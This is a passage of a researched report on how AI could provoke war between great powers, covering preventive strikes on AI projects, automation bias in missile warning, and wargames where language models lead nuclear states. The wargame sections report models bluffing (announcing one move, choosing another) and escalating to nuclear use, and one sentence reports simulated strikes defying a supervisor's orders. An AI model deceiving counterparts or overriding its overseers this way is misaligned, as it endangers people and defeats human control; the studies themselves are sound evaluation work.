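The last route is economic. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth could reach tens of per cent a year and that a state with a lead in AI could produce billions of drones. But nuclear weapons have already weakened the link between wealth and security. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

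In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that the nature of war would limit the gains from AI even on a conventional battlefield. Soldiers avoid being predictable, so no plan wins every time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was brilliant, but it was a gamble that French and British generals could have defeated by reacting sooner. AI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Speed would help more, but in Ukraine each side has answered new drones with jamming and netting. An army that relied on advanced machines would also have to keep replacing them.

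Weisiger's argument casts more doubt on a sudden victory than on the value of a long industrial lead. If one side could build a hundred drones for every one its enemy built, it could lose most of them and keep fighting. A state without nuclear weapons would have good reason to fear such a rival, and so would a nuclear state fighting over distant territory. Fearon accepts that AI might help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a serious shift in power but would fall far short of Bostrom's standard. Weisiger adds that the United States easily defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted there.

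Nobody can rule out a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the argument that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, there is no limit to the threats we can invent. The sensible policy would then be to destroy all such research, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. But he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. The gorilla argument is a reason to keep some doubt, but a government cannot learn from it how likely the danger is or whether a lead of a few months would be enough.

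The lead might not last, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal American algorithms, or even the finished model, and start its own intelligence explosion. If theft is as easy as he fears, the United States is unlikely to keep a monopoly for long unless its laboratories become much more secure.

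### How likely is a preventive attack?

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) considered what governments would do if progress towards AGI continued quickly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. RAND's retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, contains the same finding. It is two analysts' judgement about an event with no close precedent, so it deserves less weight than a measured frequency.

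Their framework is still useful because it shows what would have to change for the risk to rise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). They are the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The first three also appear in the bargaining model. The fourth matters because a government that expects to live peacefully with a stronger state has much less to fear from its rise. Britain, for example, does not plan to attack American data centres to prevent a US lead in AI.

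According to the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that whoever builds it first will stay ahead, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. A leader might easily hold one or two of these beliefs but is less likely to hold them all. Someone who thinks AI is about to transform the world may also think that bombing a few buildings would not stop it for long.

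Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is surprising because most discussion of preventive war concerns the state that is falling behind. A likely explanation is that the leader would already have seen what AGI could do, so it would no longer have to rely on predictions. It might also have better weapons for the attack and better protection against retaliation. Mueller also mentions this possibility. If they are right, preventing an attack would require restraining the leader as well as reassuring the state that is behind.

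Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even though those missiles would not have given Moscow anything like permanent domination.

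### When states have struck, and when they have not

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest historical comparison, because governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival before it obtained the weapons.

| Target | What the other government did | How could the target hit back? | What happened next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | It had no nuclear weapons until 1949, but its army threatened Western Europe | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
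| China, 1963–64 | The United States studied an attack and decided against it | It had no nuclear weapons, but it could widen a war in Asia | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack and held back | It had a few nuclear weapons and a huge army | The two countries began border talks |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | It had few good options, and it was already at war with Iran | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
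| Iran, 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | It had missiles and drones, but no nuclear weapons | The war lasted 12 days, and inspectors lost track of enriched uranium |

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, and some prominent people wanted it to use the threat of war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. President Truman refused to start a war. His advisers gave some of the reasons in NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper. They thought that an atomic attack alone would not force Moscow to surrender, that Soviet troops could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

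President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. In 1963 he had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

In both cases, the United States could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation against its own cities. A government deciding whether to attack an American or Chinese AI project today would face that risk. The record therefore supports Burdette and Demelash, at least about open military attacks. Even the threat of conventional retaliation has sometimes been enough to deter an attack. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site, but North Korean guns could reach Seoul, and Washington made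 a deal instead.

Israel attacked when it thought it could bear the response. Its 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Iraq then put more money and people into a hidden nuclear programme. Bombing an AI project could have the same effect, since a government that had lost a visible data centre would have strong reason to hide or bury the next one.

The nuclear comparison may make an attack on a rival's AI program look less likely than it is. When the Soviet Union got the bomb, the United States lost its monopoly but kept its own arsenal. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would fear losing any ability to resist. Mueller notes that Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly. Most of the cases in the table also concern bombing,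 and the past restraint of nuclear powers is much weaker evidence that they would refrain from sabotage. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet worm well before they bombed its nuclear sites.

### An advantage that exists only on paper

Even a sound argument that AI cannot defeat nuclear deterrence will not prevent an attack unless leaders believe it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had weapons programmes that it no longer had.

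Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AI could transform the world, those leaders may prepare for it properly, but they may also become more willing to attack. Aschenbrenner wrote his essays to persuade Americans to take the race seriously, but a Chinese official who believed them would have reason to fear American success. Weisiger likewise thinks preventive attacks would be unlikely if policymakers shared his doubts about what AI can achieve in war.

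False fears would be most dangerous in a crisis that had started over something else. Fearon thinks leaders would be unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike outside a crisis merely because AI had improved their odds. He worries more about a confrontation in which each side fears the other is about to shoot. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory.

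Chinese leaders may not share the American view of the race. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system developed by a private company. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to be sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism lowers the risk of an attack for now, although leaders who changed their minds late might feel they had very little time to act.

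### What a rival could see

A government deciding whether to attack would need to know how close its rival was to a decisive lead. Some of the evidence is easy to find. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and analysts can use the images to estimate how many chips the site could run. Companies also release models that anyone can test.

These clues are of little help with the most important questions. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company may have a much better model that it has not released, or a new method that gets more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that the available tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to.

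Governments misjudged nuclear programmes too, although these were easier to observe than AI research. In 1948 American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came almost four years earlier. In the months before China's first test, American analysts studied photographs of its nuclear sites and expected a plutonium bomb. The fallout showed that China had used uranium. Crossing a threshold in AI research may leave no such physical evidence.

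Spies could fill some of the gaps. Delaney expects China to track the technical work inside American projects, because he doubts that their security will keep it out. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Both could be right, because a spy who read every message in a laboratory would know what its researchers knew, but they may not know whether their next system will be a modest improvement or the start of an intelligence explosion. Better security would protect the laboratory's lead, but the rival would then have to judge its progress from satellite photographs and the laboratory's public claims.

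## How could military use of AI start or widen a war?

A war over a rival's AI project would begin with a deliberate attack, but military AI could also cause a war that nobody chose, or one that a leader chose because of a machine's mistake. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it never intended because equipment fails, someone makes a mistake or leaders lack full control of their forces. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without realizing that it has crossed a line its adversary cares about. If a drone strayed over a border and opened fire, that would be accidental escalation. A deliberate cyberattack on an air-defence network would be inadvertent escalation if the attacker did not know that the network also carried warnings of nuclear attack.

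Armed forces already use AI to plan strikes and choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it, so that person may not know exactly what it will strike or when.

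### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose an air-defence battery mistakes a patrol aircraft for an incoming missile and shoots it down. The aircraft's commanders do not know it was a mistake, so they assume the attack was deliberate and bomb the battery. The battery's commanders may still believe their system correctly identified a missile, so they see the bombing as unprovoked and retaliate.

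The opening steps of this sequence occurred within the American-led coalition during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In March 2003 one Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, who had seen the missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

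Between those two shootings, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him. It belonged to a friendly Patriot battery. The Register (2004) reported that he assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, and that a journalist at the scene thought the battery was under Iraqi mortar fire.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found several causes. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Army had also trained crews to trust the software. Its largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

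These mistakes went no further because the people involved were allies and soon worked out what had happened. Enemies would be less likely to believe such an explanation, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. CNAS asks what would happen if one country's autonomous ship collided with another's, or if an AI system launched a cyberattack against the wrong target. It wants the United States and China to discuss such cases beforehand, so that each can tell the other's accidents from deliberate attacks.

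The record of past accidents between hostile states is fairly reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that such accidents have often raised tensions but have not led to escalation. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, including an American congressman, according to *Army of None*, AI and Faith's review of Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. The United States did not retaliate with force. In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, yet later that month Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

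The *Vincennes* case also shows that human error can be hard to separate from machine error. Defense One (2015) cites it as an example of human error, but *Machine Failing* (2024) lists it, along with the Patriot shootings, among accidents that flaws in military software development helped cause. If badly designed software misleads the crew, requiring a person to approve each shot will not prevent the accident.

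Washington had days to decide what to do about the Korean airliner. The danger would be greater if the armed forces had authorized their machines to respond within seconds.

### Machines that provoke each other

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when an automated program started selling a very large number of contracts tied to US share prices. Other programs bought and resold them within seconds, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes. Software at a Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, which broke the cycle, and the index recovered most of the drop within about twenty minutes.

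In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at CNAS, raised the concern that there could be a "flash war", in which systems interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly.

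Defense One mentions a simpler example of such a feedback loop, between the pricing software of two sellers on Amazon. In 2011 one seller's software set the price of a book about flies at 1.27 times its competitor's, while the competitor's software charged very slightly less than the first seller. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million, even though both programs followed their owners' instructions.

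Suppose two navies have automated systems that answer each hostile act with one k times as strong. After n responses, the force in use will be kⁿ times its starting level. If k is 1.27, it will be about eleven times as strong after ten responses, while if k is 0.8, it will have shrunk to about a tenth. Flash escalation therefore depends on how the systems' owners have programmed them to respond, and on whether each system correctly estimates the strength of the other's actions. A system programmed to respond mildly could still escalate if it misclassified jamming as the start of a missile attack.

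An automated ship might detect an unfamiliar drone and jam its signals. The drone's software could treat the jamming as a sign of attack and call in other drones. The ship's software could then detect several drones closing in and open fire. If the first message about the jamming reached an officer on shore after the shooting had started, the officer would see an enemy firing at friendly forces without knowing what led up to it.

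Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains why governments might accept this risk. AI appeals to armed forces partly because it lets them act before an opponent can react. A commander who thinks the enemy's systems will respond within seconds has reason to authorize responses in advance, because waiting for approval could mean losing the battle. If the enemy's commander does the same, neither side gains an advantage in speed, and both lose time in which someone might have noticed a mistake. At a discussion described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed could bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

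Fear of losing a conventional war within hours could also lead leaders to adopt launch on warning, which means firing their nuclear missiles before the enemy's have landed, or to authorize lower-ranking commanders to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes, as a reason to doubt this, that nuclear states already plan for a conventional war going badly and very quickly. But those plans may not allow for how much sooner leaders would have to decide.

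The comparison with the stock market has limits. A computer can sell a share in a thousandth of a second, but a drone must fly to its target, which leaves people some time to intervene. Cyberattacks and jamming have almost no travel time, so they are the most plausible setting for a true flash war. War is also harder to stop and undo than trading. One exchange could stop everyone trading, and regulators could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but a navy can switch off only its own systems, and the other side's may continue to attack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless some mechanism can stop it on all sides.

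A flash war could also include human decisions. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional account of a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side used fully autonomous weapons and the leaders themselves gave the order. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but the sequence is plausible. Machines could create a crisis that leaves leaders so little time to decide that they order a nuclear strike.

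### Warning, advice and the order to launch

Nuclear command and control has been partly automated for decades. Satellites and radars raise alarms by themselves, and communication systems relay orders. In the United States, a person had to activate the message ordering a nuclear attack, but the system then delivered it to the forces automatically. AI could take over more of this work at three points.

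The most likely use of AI in nuclear command is early warning, where a program trained to recognize missile launches might spot one sooner than a person could. It would have to learn mostly from simulations because there have been almost no nuclear attacks. An enemy might also find ways to deceive it. AI could also advise leaders by summarizing the situation and suggesting responses. It would not control weapons in this role, but Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation could narrow the options that leaders consider. The most extreme step would be to give a machine some of the authority to launch.

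The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation with its "dead hand" system, Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Accounts differ on the details and on whether the system was ever fully in service.

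*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument in favour of such systems. An enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the leadership, so it would have less reason to strike first. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died would also be under less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. But the sensors could not identify whose bomb had exploded, and a broken communication link would look much the same as a dead high command. The system might have made a hasty launch by frightened leaders less likely, while creating a new way for an accident to become a nuclear war.

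Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that it is effectively impossible to guarantee both. Perimeter was meant to meet the first requirement, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for upholding the second.

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, Petrov was on duty when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches with its highest level of confidence. His job was to tell his superiors if an attack was under way. He thought the odds that it was real were about even, but he reported a malfunction, and the alarm was indeed false. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles.

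### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate sensor can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way on a given occasion. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack.

Over 100,000 such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give a false alarm on 999 of the 99,900 occasions without an attack. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real. An officer who heard that the sensor was "99 per cent accurate" might easily assume that an alarm was 99 per cent likely to be real.

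The Patriot crews in Iraq faced a real version of this problem. The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles in the areas that Patriot was defending, against some 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, or only one for every 20,500 flights. But according to Hawley, American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets that the system classified as missiles, so nearly one in five of those targets was a friendly aircraft.

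The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. An officer who thought an alarm from the sensor in the example was as likely to be real as false must have put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 100 before it. If a crisis raised that figure to 1 in 10, the same alarm would seem about 92 per cent likely to be real. This is reasonable if the enemy is that likely to attack, but if each government is merely frightened of the other, it will find false alarms convincing just when it has the least time to check them.

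### How automation bias can cancel a human pause

A pause is useful if the officer can look for other evidence. Suppose he checks each alarm against a ground radar that is as accurate as the satellite and whose errors are independent of the satellite's, and passes on only the alarms that the radar confirms. He will pass on about ten of the 999 false alarms and 98 of the 99 real ones. About 91 per cent of the alarms that reach his superiors will now be real.

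Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. If the officer sometimes passes on the satellite's alarm without checking it, much of the benefit disappears.

| What the officer does | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Chance that an alarm he passes on is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every alarm against the radar | 98 | 10 | 91% |
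| Skips the check for one alarm in ten | 98 | 109 | 47% |
| Skips the check for half of the alarms | 99 | 504 | 16% |
| Never checks | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The drop is steep because false alarms far outnumber real ones. An officer who was careful nine times out of ten would still pass on more false alarms than real warnings. The table also assumes that the radar and the satellite make errors independently. If they used similar AI software, trained on the same simulated attacks, they might make the same mistakes, and then even careful checking would add little.

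The F/A-18 shooting shows how a pause can fail. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby to give people time for a second look. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But their computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile hit the F/A-18 instead. The officer either did not know that his order would lead to a launch or forgot in the rush.

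CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organizations, and all three contributed to the Patriot failures. The crews had too little training, in automatic mode they could do little to influence a decision except stop it, and the Army encouraged them to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so inexperience with a new technology cannot explain them.

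Petrov resisted automation bias, but one case is weak evidence that future officers would do the same. He had reason to doubt the warning he saw, because an attack with only five missiles made little sense. A more sophisticated system might give a false alarm that looked entirely plausible and came with an explanation.

### Could AI make mistakes less likely?

The same arithmetic is also a reason to use AI for early warning, if it works. If a better program cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about half of the alarms in the example would be real, instead of 9 per cent. The program might also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise first strike less tempting to an enemy. People who judge warnings without AI also make mistakes, especially when tired or frightened.

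Since a long-range missile arrives within half an hour, recognizing a launch two minutes sooner could give leaders valuable extra time. Horowitz thinks this could allow slower and more careful thinking in a crisis, but it would do so only if governments used the time to check the warning. They might instead use it to prepare an earlier launch, or they might put fewer officers on watch because the software seemed so reliable.

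He also expects armed forces to be cautious, because they want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Hawley's experience gives less reason to trust military caution. For years the Army formally met its own requirement for human control of Patriot, but Hawley says this often meant little more than having somebody sit at the console.

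Horowitz tries to reconcile these views by suggesting that trust in a technology changes over time. People may trust it too much at first, then too little after some accidents, even as it improves. With experience, their trust should come to match what it can do. He thinks the risk to stability is greatest in the early period of overconfidence. Too little trust can also cause accidents if officers ignore a system that correctly identifies a warning as false, although he suggests that slightly too much doubt might help protect against automation bias. This is a theory about how armed forces will learn, and he acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear systems. Experience is also unusually hard to gain in nuclear warning, because officers will see many exercises and false alarms but hopefully never a real attack.

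Some countries will probably be more cautious than others. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to accept the risks of automation, while more vulnerable nuclear states, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. Autocratic rulers who fear a coup may also prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey or, like Petrov, doubt the system. If an AI race made governments doubt that their submarines and missile trucks would survive an attack, more of them would have a reason to automate.

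### How often states strike first out of fear

A false alarm leads to war only if someone acts on it, and the historical record suggests that governments rarely do. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 1995 article that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. He counted only three in the past century, according to the Carnegie Council: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* puts the combined share of pre-emptive and preventive wars at 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars. The two findings are compatible if most of the wars in that 29 per cent were preventive.

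The bargaining model helps explain why pre-emptive wars are rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that the advantage of striking first must outweigh the costs of war before it rules out every peaceful settlement. Suppose two evenly matched states would each lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. If surprise gave no advantage, each would accept any deal worth at least 40 per cent of the stakes. If the side that struck first had a 55 per cent chance of winning, each would want at least 45 per cent, and the range of possible deals would shrink by half. If that chance were above 60 per cent, no deal would satisfy both. Weapons that reward speed narrow the range of deals, though nuclear retaliation would make war so costly that the advantage would have to be far greater to rule out a settlement.

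Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that one alarm or one lost aircraft will usually start a war. It is weaker evidence about automated forces, because people made the decisions over days or weeks in all three of his cases. The count also leaves out near misses such as Petrov's. One of the three cases, China's intervention in Korea, widened a war that had already begun. Once two countries are fighting, each has good reason to expect another attack, so a false alarm is more believable, and their automated systems are already switched on.

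## What do wargames, experiments and recent wars show about AI and escalation?

No two countries have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have to use simulations to study how AI would behave in one. In most of these experiments a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays the leader of a country in a crisis. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a widely reported tournament of this kind and described it in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

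### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne set three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each player led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game.

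In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. Eight of the options involved some concession, and no player chose any of them. After one side made a nuclear move, even if it was only a threat, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne called the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". The 95 per cent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to a separate, milder finding, the share of games in which both players made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations.

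Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice through a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. Under this rule, each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. In both accidental cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen very aggressive moves short of all-out war. The accident rate is Payne's assumption, and it is far higher than the record of real nuclear forces would suggest, since no country has ever launched a nuclear attack by accident. The aftermath of the accidents is more informative. Only the player whose move had gone wrong learned that it was an accident, and in some games that model wrote that it could benefit because its rival might now think it reckless.

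In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other two models. In scenarios with one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features, but the pattern resembles the logic of preventive war. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, the models argued in every game for acting before the balance shifted. These arguments are weak evidence about real governments because Payne's scenario included the statement that "this opportunity may not come again".

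### Does the game or the model cause the escalation?

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results from their own wargame, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). The game involved two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players found a way out of the crisis after some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players found a way out without any demonstrations. Nuclear strikes began only when the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

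League and Dawson suspect that goals of this kind cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. Payne's rules give their idea some support because they rewarded whichever side escalated further, and a player that made a concession would usually have lost ground at once. But the rules cannot fully explain the escalation, because in the only game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns under the same rules and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

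In a much larger experiment that did not use a game, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 short scenarios and asked what a state should do (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

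Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a situation where deterrence played no part. Each model chose the last move of a board game in which only its side had nuclear weapons. Launching won the game immediately, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs when it was losing badly, but never when it was level or ahead.

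The same model, GPT-5.2, took part in all three of these experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | It leads a nuclear power against another nuclear power | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | As above, but the game ends at a fixed time | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | It answers a single question by choosing from a list | Under 2% of answers |
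| Touchent, in English | It advises a state that wins by launching and faces no retaliation | 100% of runs |

Some of this spread arises because a long game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, and both players made a choice on each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, roughly half the share Payne observed. The rules, the deadlines and the models' reactions to each other must account for the rest.

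Small changes in the instructions also made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while the same English question with an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing more often links nuclear weapons with their victims, but nobody outside the companies can check the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

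Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, offer a related explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Language models learn about nuclear strategy from published texts, which are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and discuss their doubts in private. A model's training data would therefore contain far more about winning a nuclear confrontation than about accepting defeat to avoid one.

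League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap way to test these explanations: researchers could run one model a few hundred times in one scenario, changing only the goals or only the form of the moves. More repetition without such changes would not help much. They compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. The comparison also applies to the 380,000 answers that Jensen and colleagues collected, because they had no answers from human experts for comparison.

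### Earlier experiments with older models

Two years before Payne's tournament, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues raised similar concerns in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Their models ran invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that included trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model simulated the consequences. All five models tested escalated in some way, and the escalation was hard to predict, according to the team's summary, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

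In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national security experts play the same two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Most later studies lack such a comparison. The game had no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players before acting. These simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds on their choices.

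In 2025, researchers repeated this kind of test with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the researchers found similar problems, including nuclear strikes that defied a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent them.

The models in the 2026 experiments play with more sophistication. Payne's kept track of their opponents' reputations and bluffed. Claude usually did what it had announced on minor moves, but at the middle and upper levels of the escalation ladder it often went further. It is much less clear whether the newer models are also more aggressive. Rivera's models seldom used nuclear weapons, those of Jensen and colleagues hardly ever recommended using them, and Payne's used them in nearly every game, but each team set its models a different task. Payne also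 expected newer versions to replace his models soon, so even his results describe systems that armed forces may never use.

### Leaders who ask a machine for advice

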